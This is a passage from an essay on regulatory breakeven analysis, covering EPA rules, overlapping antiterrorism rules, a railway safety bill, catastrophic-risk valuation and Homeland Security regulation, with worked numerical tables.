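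An agency can do any of this and still calculate a breakeven value. Farber objected mainly to treating the method as the controlling test, and he noted that Sunstein had no studies showing that officials who use it make better decisions. This complaint is fair, but Farber had no such studies of scenarios or written descriptions either.

Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, took a position between the two, calling breakeven analysis useful but second best because an actual estimate would tell regulators far more. Economists once thought it impossible to put a value on small changes in the risk of death or on the damage from carbon emissions, but agencies now use figures for both. On this view, breakeven analysis does harm if it leads agencies to stop looking for better evidence.

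### How often important benefits go uncounted

Sinden examined how common the problem is at the EPA, which people often describe as the federal agency best at this work. She started with the analyses for all 52 major final EPA rules whose OIRA review ended between October 2002 and September 2015, then excluded seven that differed in kind, such as those for rules that loosened existing requirements. All 45 remaining analyses left several kinds of benefit without a dollar value. In 36 of them (80%), the EPA described some of these benefits as important, significant or substantial, although in nine of the 36 it used qualifiers like "potentially".

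The missing benefits often included the main purpose of the rule. Fifteen of the rules targeted toxic air pollutants, and in 13 of those the EPA put no dollar value on reducing the toxic pollutants. Where it had a benefits figure, almost all of the value came from reducing soot, which the same equipment also did. Masur and Posner (2016) described a mercury rule that cost $9.6 billion. The only mercury-related benefits the EPA counted were avoided harms to the children of women who ate contaminated fish.

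The EPA blamed missing data, methods, time or money when it left benefits unquantified. Sinden found no case in which it argued that a benefit was impossible to price in principle. This supports Revesz's view that most unquantified benefits are ones nobody has quantified yet. At least at the EPA, then, the hard question is usually about facts rather than how much dignity is worth.

Sinden's count relies on how the EPA described its rules' uncounted benefits, and an agency that wants to defend an expensive rule has a reason to call those benefits significant. But the EPA did not need that argument for most of the rules, because their monetized benefits already exceeded their costs. For 15 rules, costs exceeded monetized benefits over at least part of the estimated range. The EPA called the uncounted benefits important in eight of those rules, and it did a breakeven analysis for only three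 of the eight.

She objected that breakeven analysis is crude and depends on intuition, and the three cases partly support her. One was a 2012 rule on oil and gas sites that cut emissions of volatile organic compounds, which help form smog and soot. The EPA calculated that if the rule had no other benefits, these cuts would have to be worth $2,900 a ton for it to break even. Studies of eight cities had put the health benefits from reduced soot at $280 to $7,000 a ton. The breakeven value fell inside that range, and the EPA did not trust the range for rural gas fields. It concluded that there was "a reasonable chance" that benefits exceeded costs. The other two rules limited the number of fish and other creatures that power plants kill when they draw in cooling water, and the EPA had no data for whole groups of species.

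Sunstein has no way to produce bounds in the cooling-water cases. Officials can use a conditional justification to identify what they need to find out, but they still have to decide without that information.

Sinden also objected that clearing a breakeven value does not show that a rule is the best one available. Testing each added requirement separately partly answers this objection, but only if the agency has analyzed more than one version of the rule. In 18 of the 45 analyses, the EPA considered only the rule it adopted.

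### Several rules that claim the same risk

Sound judgments about each rule can still produce a bad set of rules. The appendix to Sunstein's article lists a separate breakeven value for each of several antiterrorism rules, including one on identity cards at ports and one on sales of ammonium nitrate, which can be made into bombs. Separate tests are fine unless two rules guard against the same attack, in which case both may be credited with preventing it.

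Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $3 billion. Five agencies each propose a rule against it that costs $9 million a year. Each rule breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, or 30% of the baseline risk, and each agency reasonably concludes that its rule would do so. But to break even together, the five rules would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points, and the total risk is only 1 point. The rules would cost $45 million a year, which is more than the $30 million expected yearly loss without any of them.

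At most three of the rules can break even. If each of the first three really removed 0.3 points, only 0.1 would remain for the other two. A more realistic assumption is that each rule stops 30% of the attacks that get past the earlier ones:

| Rule | Risk before the rule | Risk reduction | Losses prevented a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00% | 0.30 points | $9.0 million | $9 million |
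| Second | 0.70% | 0.21 points | $6.3 million | $9 million |
| Third | 0.49% | 0.15 points | $4.4 million | $9 million |
| Fourth | 0.34% | 0.10 points | $3.1 million | $9 million |
| Fifth | 0.24% | 0.07 points | $2.2 million | $9 million |

Only the first rule breaks even. Together, the five rules prevent about $25 million of losses a year but cost $45 million, even though every agency was right about how well its rule would work on its own.

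To avoid this double claiming, each agency has to lower its estimate of the baseline risk to account for the rules already in place, or the agencies have to test all the rules together. Neither is easy when different agencies issue the rules in different years. OIRA reviews all of them, so it is better placed than any single agency to notice double claiming.

### A breakeven value used against a bill

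Opponents of a rule can also argue from a breakeven value. Stout (2026) did so in *The Wrong Track*, a brief against the Railway Safety Act written for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank whose donors include companies. Members of Congress first proposed the act after a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, releasing hazardous chemicals and catching fire. Senators reintroduced it in February 2026. The bill would require two-person crews on the largest railroads' freight trains, set standards for trackside detectors that spot failing equipment, and speed up the replacement of older tank cars.

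Stout assumed that the Act would cost $10 billion over ten years. The average rail incident does about $122,000 of property damage, so the Act would have to prevent roughly 80,000 incidents to break even. Derailments involving 40 or more loaded cars do about $2.6 million of damage each, so the Act would have to prevent nearly 4,000 of those, or about 385 a year. The largest railroads have only a few hundred derailments a year on their main lines. Stout concluded that no realistic set of mandates could prevent enough accidents.

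He was right to compare the breakeven value with the number of accidents that happen, because no rule can prevent more than that. But rejecting a rule on this basis requires an upper bound on the harm from each accident, and property damage is closer to a lower bound. It leaves out deaths, injuries, evacuations and contaminated land, the harms that made East Palestine a national issue. An average is also a poor guide to the harm from the rare disaster that the bill's supporters are worried about.

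The cost is also uncertain. Stout took the $10 billion figure from a different mandate, a 2008 requirement for automatic braking systems that cost freight railroads $10 billion to $15 billion. The only estimate he cites for part of the Act is $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, for the spacing of detectors. He also cites better evidence on that provision, a study commissioned by Minnesota's legislature. The study modeled three detector spacings on nearly 1,000 miles of smaller railroads' track, and in every case the running costs exceeded the safety benefits the analysts could quantify.

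Suppose a disaster like East Palestine costs $1 billion in total. If the Act costs $10 billion, it would have to prevent ten such disasters in a decade to break even. That seems far too many, so Stout's conclusion would still hold. The detector requirement alone, at $2.2 billion, would have to prevent about one every four and a half years. That is still a demanding test, but a railroad engineer could argue about whether the detectors would meet it, which would be hard to do with a figure of 80,000 incidents.

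## When the loss is catastrophic and its probability unknown

The disasters in the examples so far would each cost at most about $10 billion. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cost more than a hundred thousand times as much, and the breakeven value falls in proportion. The table shows the breakeven values for a rule that costs $1 billion a year, with each death valued at $13.7 million, the Department of Transportation's figure.

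| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Yearly risk reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13.7 billion | 7.3 percentage points |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | 1 in 13,700 |
| 183 million | $2.5 quadrillion | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 5 billion | $69 quadrillion | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rows describe the same event. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If everyone on Earth faces the same risk, about 183 million of the dead would be Americans.

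### Putting a price on mass death

A loss of $2.5 quadrillion, or $2,500 trillion, is roughly eighty years of American economic output. No country could pay that much, but none has to, because the analyst multiplies the loss by a small fall in probability, and the product can be a sensible amount. If a rule lowers each American's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the standard value implies that each would pay $1,370 for it. For a reduction of 1 in 10, it implies $1.37 million each, which most people don't have.

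The value of a statistical life remains valid as long as the change in each person's risk is small, no matter how many people would die together. Parson notes in *The Big One* (2007) that consistent theories of risk give a constant value of life for all risks below a certain level, typically about one in a thousand.

Parson was reviewing *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), in which Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed cutting the value of a life about a hundredfold for risks smaller than one in a million. Posner argued partly that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson replied that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, as most catastrophes are. The cut also has the strange result that Posner put the loss from an asteroid that kills everybody at $600 trillion, less than the $3 quadrillion he gave for one that kills 1.5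 billion people.

It is harder to say whether five billion deaths at once are worse than five billion separate deaths. The economist Zeckhauser observes that thousands of people die every day and nobody counts that as a social catastrophe. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks to individuals, whose families, employers and hospitals would remain if they died. In a global catastrophe, survivors would lose their families, employers and hospitals too. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value per death for another reason. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. The same could apply to famine after a nuclear war.

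Very large costs create a different problem. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, build on their earlier finding that decisions to avert major catastrophes depend on one another, which makes simple benefit-cost analysis unreliable. Suppose averting each of four catastrophes would take a quarter of a country's income. Each effort might be worthwhile alone, but all four would leave people nothing to live on. This interdependence matters little for a $1 billion rule but a great deal for proposals that would take a noticeable share of national income.

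### Foreigners, future generations and the discount rate

Counting all 5 billion deaths instead of only the American ones multiplies the loss by 27. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 directs agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. In its 2023 revision, OMB allowed agencies to count foreigners in the main analysis in some cases, such as when doing so might induce other countries to regulate too. Whose deaths are counted can determine whether a program is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion program that would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their most cautious assumptions, the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

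Discounting matters most when people pay now for protection much later. A loss of $1 quadrillion a hundred years from now has a present value of $138 trillion at a discount rate of 2%, $52 trillion at 3%, and about $1.2 trillion at 7%. To break even, $1 billion spent today would have to lower the probability of that loss by 1 in 138,000 at 2% and by about 1 in 1,150 at 7%. If a rule's costs and its protection arrive in the same years, the discount rate hardly changes the breakeven reduction in probability.

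Febrizio and colleagues record that the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 set a default discount rate of 2%. The reinstated 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. A peer reviewer who advised OMB on the draft revision wrote in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the reviewers thought the proposed changes to discounting and scope were ill-advised.

LawAI, a research group on law and AI, wanted OMB to go further and use a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. It argued that the usual reason for discounting, that a resource can be invested to yield more later, fails if the resource is gone for good. This is true of the thing lost, but not of the money spent on protecting it, which society could invest in the meantime, perhaps in better protection.

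OMB also added a footnote to the 2023 circular about regulations that might prevent a catastrophe. OMB wrote that it "may be appropriate" for agencies issuing them to consider long-run effects on future generations as well as effects on the immediate victims. LawAI had welcomed this footnote in the draft and suggested that OMB strengthen it by requiring agencies to consider long-run effects over a minimum period. It also suggested clarifying that the "important" and "likely" effects agencies must analyze include catastrophic threats, even very improbable ones.

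In its comment, LawAI also recommended that agencies treat future generations as a group when they study who gains and loses from a rule. It wanted OIRA to review as significant any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, even if the rule's costs were small.

OMB kept the optional wording, and the footnote lapsed with the rest of the revision in 2025. The wider OIRA review would have helped breakeven analysis most, since it would have made agencies examine low-cost rules that affect very large risks. Requiring agencies to consider very improbable threats is riskier, because they would need a way to tell real threats from imaginary ones. LawAI itself asked OMB for more guidance on modeling such risks.

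### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the loss has been a single number, but a catastrophe can vary in severity. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that under some conditions the average loss across all the possibilities is infinite. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

One condition concerns how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, a $10 billion disaster 1%, and a $100 billion disaster 0.1%. Each adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. If the pattern continues, each tenfold larger disaster adds another $100 million, and the total grows without limit. Such a distribution has a fat tail. If each tenfold larger disaster were instead a hundred times less likely, the disasters would add $100 million, $10 million, $1 million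 and so on, and the total would stay below $112 million.

Weitzman expected fat tails because nobody has enough experience of catastrophes to know how widely their outcomes vary. The analyst has to average over many possible spreads, including some that make extreme outcomes fairly common, and this fattens the tail. New data reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Money losses can't exceed what people have, so the theorem also needs a condition about how much people mind becoming poor. In the formulas economists commonly use, the harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. Suppose each halving of income does twice as much harm as the one before and is half as likely to happen. The two effects cancel, so each further halving adds the same amount to the expected harm. Finally, the analyst must know of no firm limit on the damage.

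If all this holds, the expected loss is infinite. Dividing any cost by an infinite loss gives a breakeven value of zero, so any rule that reduces the risk even slightly passes.

The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?* reports Nordhaus's calculation that the theorem implies the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. By the breakeven formula, that payment is justified only if the strike would cost at least a trillion trillion dollars, or billions of years of world output. In practice, people spend perhaps $4 million a year on the danger.

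Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) later described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. The infinity disappears once the analyst caps the harm, but the cap may then largely determine the answer. In the first example above, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion raises the expected loss from $400 million to $700 million a year. If the tail is a little fatter, so that each tenfold larger disaster is one-fifth as likely, the same change of cap raises the expected loss from $1.5 billion to $12.7 billion a year. An agency that suspects a fat tail should therefore calculate its breakeven value with several caps.

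### Reading a probability from current spending

Bailey treats the $4 million a year as evidence of how much people care about asteroids, but Posner thought it showed that they were spending too little. His method, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides society's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. This is the breakeven formula C / L with current spending in place of a rule's cost. The result is the yearly probability at which the expected loss would equal the spending. Posner concluded that society should spend more if the best scientific estimate of the disaster's yearly probability is much higher than this result.

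His clearest case is an asteroid two kilometers across, which he assumed would kill 1.5 billion people. He valued each life at $2 million, less than the American figure because most victims would live in poorer countries. The loss is therefore $3 quadrillion, and dividing $4 million by that gives a breakeven probability of 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated probability of such a strike is about 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times higher.

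For a ten-kilometer asteroid, which would kill nearly everyone, he got a different answer. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at his reduced figure of $50,000. This gave an implied probability of 1 in 150 million. Such asteroids hit the Earth every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looks about right. But at $2 million a life, the implied probability drops to 1 in 6 billion, and the spending looks far too low.

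Parson objected that the method ignores whether more spending would reduce the risk. If nothing could reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it would be zero, however probable it was. Spending should equal the expected loss only if doubling the spending always halves the risk. If doubling the spending cut the risk by 7%, the right amount would be about a tenth of the expected loss.

Posner's conclusion about the smaller asteroid still holds by a wide margin after this correction. At a probability of 1 in 250,000 a year, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, so another $4 million would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by one part in 3,000. Parson accepted that the world should do more, but added that telescopes alone would not be enough, because someone also has to be able to deflect any asteroid they find.

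What counts as spending on a risk is also hard to determine. Posner estimated that a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion, including $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research against such attacks, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's account of a talk he gave, objected that he had left out intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research. The magazine guessed that including them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

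The upper guess cannot be right, because it would require $1 trillion a year of relevant spending, more than the US defense budget at the time. But even the lower guess is 50 times Posner's figure, and he gave no estimate of the true probability to compare with either. An agency testing a proposed rule has an easier job, because it needs to know only the costs the rule would add.

### Can any cost be made to break even?

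If an analyst assumes a large enough loss, almost any rule breaks even by reducing the probability of that loss by a negligible amount. In the table's last row, a rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 69 million. No study could detect a change that small, so supporters could claim that a rule surely achieves it even if the rule does nothing.

Posner's analysis of a particle collider shows how much such results can change with the assumed probability. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started the machine in 2000, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, though most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million without that risk. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year of a disaster that would cause a $600 trillion loss. This added an expected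 cost of $500 million over the machine's life and turned the net benefit into a net loss of $100 million. But scientists at CERN, the European laboratory, had put the upper bound on the probability at 1 in 500 million. Parson pointed out that this figure would reduce the expected cost to $10 million, and that the lowest of Brookhaven's bounds would reduce it to $10,000.

The objection is correct about the arithmetic, but a tiny breakeven value isn't enough for a rule to pass. An official still has to judge whether the rule lowers the risk by that much, which requires evidence that it lowers the risk at all. Past impacts show how often asteroids strike, and a telescope can find one in time for people to act. There is no comparable case for requiring laboratories to file annual safety reports until someone explains which accidents the reports would prevent. Without that explanation, the lower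 bound on the rule's benefit is zero, which is below any breakeven value.

Officials can also rank rules by how much risk each removes per dollar. If two rules guard against the same catastrophe, its size doesn't affect their ranking, so nobody can favor one rule over the other by exaggerating it. Suppose one rule costs $100 million and lowers the catastrophe's probability by 1 in 100,000, while another costs $1 billion and lowers it by 1 in 1 million. The first removes a hundred times as much risk per dollar, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone.

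Ranking options by cost per unit of benefit also has limits. OMB warned in 2023 that the option with the lowest unit cost is not always the best, because a more expensive one may do more good in total. Unit costs themselves can mislead. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates the cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01%, with asteroid defense as one of two examples. But it puts the chance of an extinction-level impact at 0.0001% a century. Even perfect asteroid defense would achieve only a hundredth of that reduction in a century, so nobody could buy the full reduction at the estimated price.

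An analyst who counts tiny chances of preventing a catastrophe must also count tiny chances of causing one. Suppose a ban on some virus research lowers the yearly probability of a laboratory-made pandemic by 1 in 10 million, but also slows work on vaccines, which raises the probability of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 2 in 10 million. Increasing the assumed death toll then makes the ban look worse. The evidence for both numbers may be equally thin, in which case an official has no good reason to believe that the ban helps.

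### Precaution and maximin

Some writers think officials should act without estimating the probability. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction.

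Sunstein's main complaint about the precautionary principle in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* is that it forbids the very measures it requires, because there are usually risks on all sides. Bans on the insecticide DDT protect birds and people, but in poor countries they remove what appears to be the most effective tool for controlling malaria. Expensive rules may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million or $15 million spent, though he says critics reasonably dispute them.

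He treated threats of extinction differently, because the risks on the other side are unlikely to be as serious. For these threats he was willing to consider maximin, a rule under which the official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The case for maximin is strongest when nobody can responsibly assign probabilities, when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others', and when avoiding that outcome does not require giving up something of great value.

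The economist John Harsanyi made a standard criticism of maximin in the 1970s: a person who followed it could never cross a street, since a car might hit her. This is a reason not to use maximin everywhere, but people know roughly how dangerous streets are, and Sunstein's argument concerns risks whose probability nobody knows. Other critics doubt that officials ever know so little about a risk. An official who can't say whether a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening this year may still be sure that the chance is below 1 in 10.

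Maximin also gives no guidance on how much to spend. It favors any rule that removes the worst outcome, whether the rule costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, unless the cost itself would be a disaster. Breakeven analysis does set a limit. If a rule costs $50 billion a year and the loss would be $2.5 quadrillion, the rule must lower the yearly risk by at least 1 in 50,000 to break even. An official who can't estimate the probability can still ask whether the evidence rules out a reduction of that size. If it doesn't, and there is a credible account of how the rule would work, precaution is a defensible reason to adopt the rule despite the doubt.

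### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify doing much more to prevent catastrophes without relying on maximin or tiny probabilities. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17% or more over the next century. If the risk is the same each decade, 17% a century is about 1.85% a decade.

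They propose a ten-year American program that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They estimate its cost at $400 billion, rounded up from about $320 billion to be safe. The largest components are pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, at about $176 billion over the decade, and a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, at about $122 billion.

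They then assume that the program would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government paid all the costs up front and the benefits came only after ten years, a 7% discount rate would reduce their value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion.

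Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the Department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio rises to over 20.

On their cautious figures, the program breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points over the decade. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, that means removing a little over 3% of the baseline risk, which is a modest requirement. If his estimates are ten times too high, the program has to remove about 33%. If they are more than thirty times too high, it cannot break even on these assumptions.

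The evidence for the 0.1 percentage points is thin. Shulman and Thornley suggest that, across a huge number of imagined worlds that fit what people now know, the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This restates the estimate in a form that is easier to picture, without adding evidence for it.

Shulman and Thornley's case for the pandemic measures has a much firmer basis. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a baseline risk of 1% a year, so the measures would break even if they cut that risk by 20%. Shulman and Thornley call this easily achievable. Specialists in disease control could dispute that without guessing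 the odds of an unprecedented event.

The calculation also gives little weight to future generations, by design. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the distant future, can argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government that acted on this argument would impose extreme costs on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose their support. They would instead count what today's citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to rebuild. A larger estimate of the future population would not by itself increase that budget.

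## What two decades of security regulations show

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set up in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, has long used breakeven analysis for rules against terrorism. It could estimate what these rules cost but not how many attacks they would prevent. *Homeland Security*, a Belfer Center notice for a talk by Jennifer Baxter, a consultant who analyzes such rules, lists three reasons. Analysts struggle to estimate how much a security measure reduces risk, there are no market data on what people would pay for that reduction, and much of the information on terrorism is classified.

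By the end of 2007, the Department of Homeland Security had issued thirteen rules big enough to need a regulatory impact analysis, together costing at least $4 billion a year. Belcore and Ellig (2008), in *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, evaluated the published analyses of all thirteen and found most of them "seriously incomplete". They did not try to judge whether the rules worked, and they acknowledged that internal discussions not reflected in the public record might have improved some of them. They blamed both Congress and the department, and asked Congress to allow more time for analysis and more freedom to choose between solutions.

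Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, the research group where Belcore and Ellig worked, later scored individual proposals. One Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposal on aircraft security included breakeven analyses for four attack scenarios. The reviewers gave it four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty and none for evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked. When TSA proposed body scanners at airports, the Mercatus Center complained that the agency had not even done a breakeven analysis and had relied on anecdotes and classified reports.

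### RAND's study of the border-document rule

In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007), LaTourrette and Willis of RAND, a policy research organization, analyzed one proposed security rule in detail. The border agency paid for the study through its consultants, Industrial Economics. At the time, Americans could return by land from Canada or Mexico without a passport. The rule would require them to carry a passport, a new passport card or a card from one of the agency's trusted-traveler programs.

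Industrial Economics had already estimated the costs. Travelers would pay for documents or lose the value of trips they no longer took, and the government would pay for card readers and extra inspections. The agency's preferred version, which exempted children under 16, would cost $360 million a year, annualized over ten years at a 3% discount rate. Estimates for other versions and other forecasts of border traffic ranged from about $260 million to $520 million.

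To estimate losses from terrorism without the rule, LaTourrette and Willis used a model that the company Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. Twice a year, the company asks a panel of experts how likely a terrorist attack is in the coming year. The experts also judge the relative likelihood of different cities, types of target and methods, from car bombs to smallpox. For each combination of method and target, the model simulates the physical damage and estimates the deaths and injuries. It then multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up.

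On the model's standard assumptions, terrorism would cause $1.3 billion of property damage, 450 deaths and about 8,350 injuries in an average year. If an analyst values each death at $3 million and all but the slightest injuries at a flat $79,000, the total loss is $2.7 billion a year, and the rule would have to reduce the country's terrorism losses by 13% to break even. If the analyst uses $6 million for each death and higher values for lasting disabilities, the total is $5.2 billion a year, and the rule would have to reduce those losses by 7%.

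LaTourrette and Willis also halved and doubled the assumed level of terrorism risk. The required effectiveness moved in the opposite direction by the same factor:

| How the analyst values casualties | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Double the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million a death, flat value for injuries | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
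| $3 million a death, injuries valued by severity | 22% | 11% | 5.6% |
| $6 million a death, flat value for injuries | 18% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| $6 million a death, injuries valued by severity | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The top row gives an upper limit on the required effectiveness because it leaves out pain, grief and lost quality of life. The required effectiveness also depends on the rule's cost. In the second row, at standard risk, a cost of $270 million would lower it from 13% to about 10%, and $520 million would raise it to 19%.

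The table may understate the uncertainty about the risk. LaTourrette and Willis wrote that this uncertainty was hard to characterize, and they tested half and double as round numbers. The historical record suggests a lower risk than any in the table. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million a year, or roughly 90 deaths a year nationwide. The model's figure of 450 is five times as high. If all its losses are too high by that factor, the required effectiveness rises from 13% to about two-thirds. The experts may have been right to expect greater losses than the historical average, since a rare attack could kill far more people than any so far, but the case for the rule then depends on their judgment.

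The study's model leaves out government buildings, members of the public who are not at work, and wider economic disruption, so it probably underestimates the losses. It also leaves out the additional smugglers that border officers might catch. Counting any of this would make the rule easier to justify. But the cost estimate also omits trade that the United States might lose with Canada and Mexico.

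LaTourrette and Willis did not say whether the rule would remove 7% or 13% of terrorism losses. To judge that, an official could first estimate how much of the risk comes from people who would cross a land border with false or missing papers. If they account for a fifth of the risk, the rule has to stop half of them to remove 10% of the total. If they account for a twentieth, the rule cannot reach 10% even by stopping them all. Mueller and Stewart, writing four years later, thought the threat in the United States came mainly from small numbers of homegrown plotters, many of whom would not need to cross a border.

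### What the method takes for granted

Agencies often report a different breakeven value, the number of attacks of one kind that a rule must prevent. LaTourrette and Willis also calculated this for a nuclear bomb in an American city. The average loss across the model's 740 nuclear scenarios was $42 billion. Using a cost of $425 million a year here, rather than $360 million, they found that the border rule would break even if it prevented one attack with that average loss every hundred years. For the worst scenario, with a loss of $625 billion, it would have to prevent one attack about every 1,400 years.

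A rule cannot meet even the seemingly modest requirement of preventing one nuclear attack a century if the chance of such an attack without the rule is below 1% a year. LaTourrette and Willis warned that such breakeven results are useful only alongside an assumption about how likely the attack is. They preferred to analyze all terrorism together, particularly for a rule that does not target a single kind of attack.

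Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, examined the department's breakeven method and the overall scale of security regulation. They found that security rules had mostly not undergone the benefit-cost analysis that agencies routinely do for transport, environmental and safety rules. One reason people gave was that the probabilities and consequences of attacks are complex or poorly understood. Farrow and Shapiro identified key implicit assumptions in the department's method. They also offered a framework for analyzing expected costs and suggested how security regulation could move toward explicit benefit-cost analysis, which they expected to be difficult.

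An agency that counts prevented attacks ignores the benefit of making attacks less deadly, as does the simplest breakeven formula. The agency also assumes that attackers stopped by the rule give up, though they might choose another target. If it compares a constant yearly cost with a constant yearly benefit, it assumes that the rule will work as well in its tenth year as in its first.

In an expected-cost analysis, the analyst has to write such assumptions down, including an estimate of the rule's effect. For the border rule, she would add the cost of each option to the terrorism losses that remain under it. Without the rule, the total is $2.7 billion a year. If the rule removes 10% of the losses, $2.43 billion remain, and the rule's $360 million cost brings the total to $2.79 billion, so the country is better off without it. If the rule removes 15%, the total falls to about $2.66 billion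 and the rule is worthwhile. The breakeven point is still 13%.

Specialists disagree about whether that commitment is worth having. In November 2011, RAND and Industrial Economics brought together experts on regulation and terrorism at the border agency's request, partly because the agency hoped to move beyond breakeven analysis. The participants did not offer a replacement. The workshop report concluded that a full benefit-cost analysis was probably neither attainable nor desirable given the uncertainty, and recommended "break-even work that is more descriptive". Participants observed that if the probability of an attack is unknowable, the two methods contain the same information, arranged differently.

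The workshop used "more descriptive" to mean that an agency should explain, step by step, how a rule would lead to fewer or less harmful attacks. For the border rule, the agency might explain that a card that is hard to forge lets officers spend less time checking identities and more time questioning suspicious travelers, so that they turn a plotter away. Outsiders could question each step. This seems more useful than a single invented probability, but an official still has to decide whether the reduction is nearer 1% or 13%. By giving a range of estimates, with the reasoning behind each end, an agency could address most of Farrow and Shapiro's concern without claiming knowledge that nobody has.

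### How many attacks would security spending have to stop?

Mueller and Stewart applied the breakeven calculation to the whole increase in American security spending after 2001. They put the increase at $75 billion a year: $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence, and $10 billion for state and local governments. This figure leaves out private spending, airport delays, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their later article, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeats the figure and compares it with about $25 billion a year before the attacks.

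They assumed, intending to be generous, that the security already in place in 2001 and a more watchful public remove 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 45%. In their main case, a typical attack causes $100 million in losses, which they called a high estimate for something like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Dividing $75 billion by 45% of $100 million gives a breakeven point of 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day.

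This figure is the number of attacks that would succeed if there were no security at all, although Mueller and Stewart described it as the number that the new security must deter, foil or protect against. On their assumptions, the older measures and the public would stop about 833 of these attacks, the new spending would stop 750, and 83 would still succeed. The new spending therefore has to prevent 750 attacks a year, or about two a day, to break even.

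| Loss from one attack | Attacks a year with no security at all | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 | 75 a year |
| $5 billion (more than the 2005 London bombings) | 33 | 15 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11) | 0.8 | 3 every 8 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb in Manhattan) | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

Even with the correction, the spending doesn't break even. If new measures stop 45% of attacks and 5% get through, the new measures stop nine attacks for every one that succeeds. One successful $100 million attack a year would imply that the new spending, which cost $75 billion, was preventing $900 million of damage.

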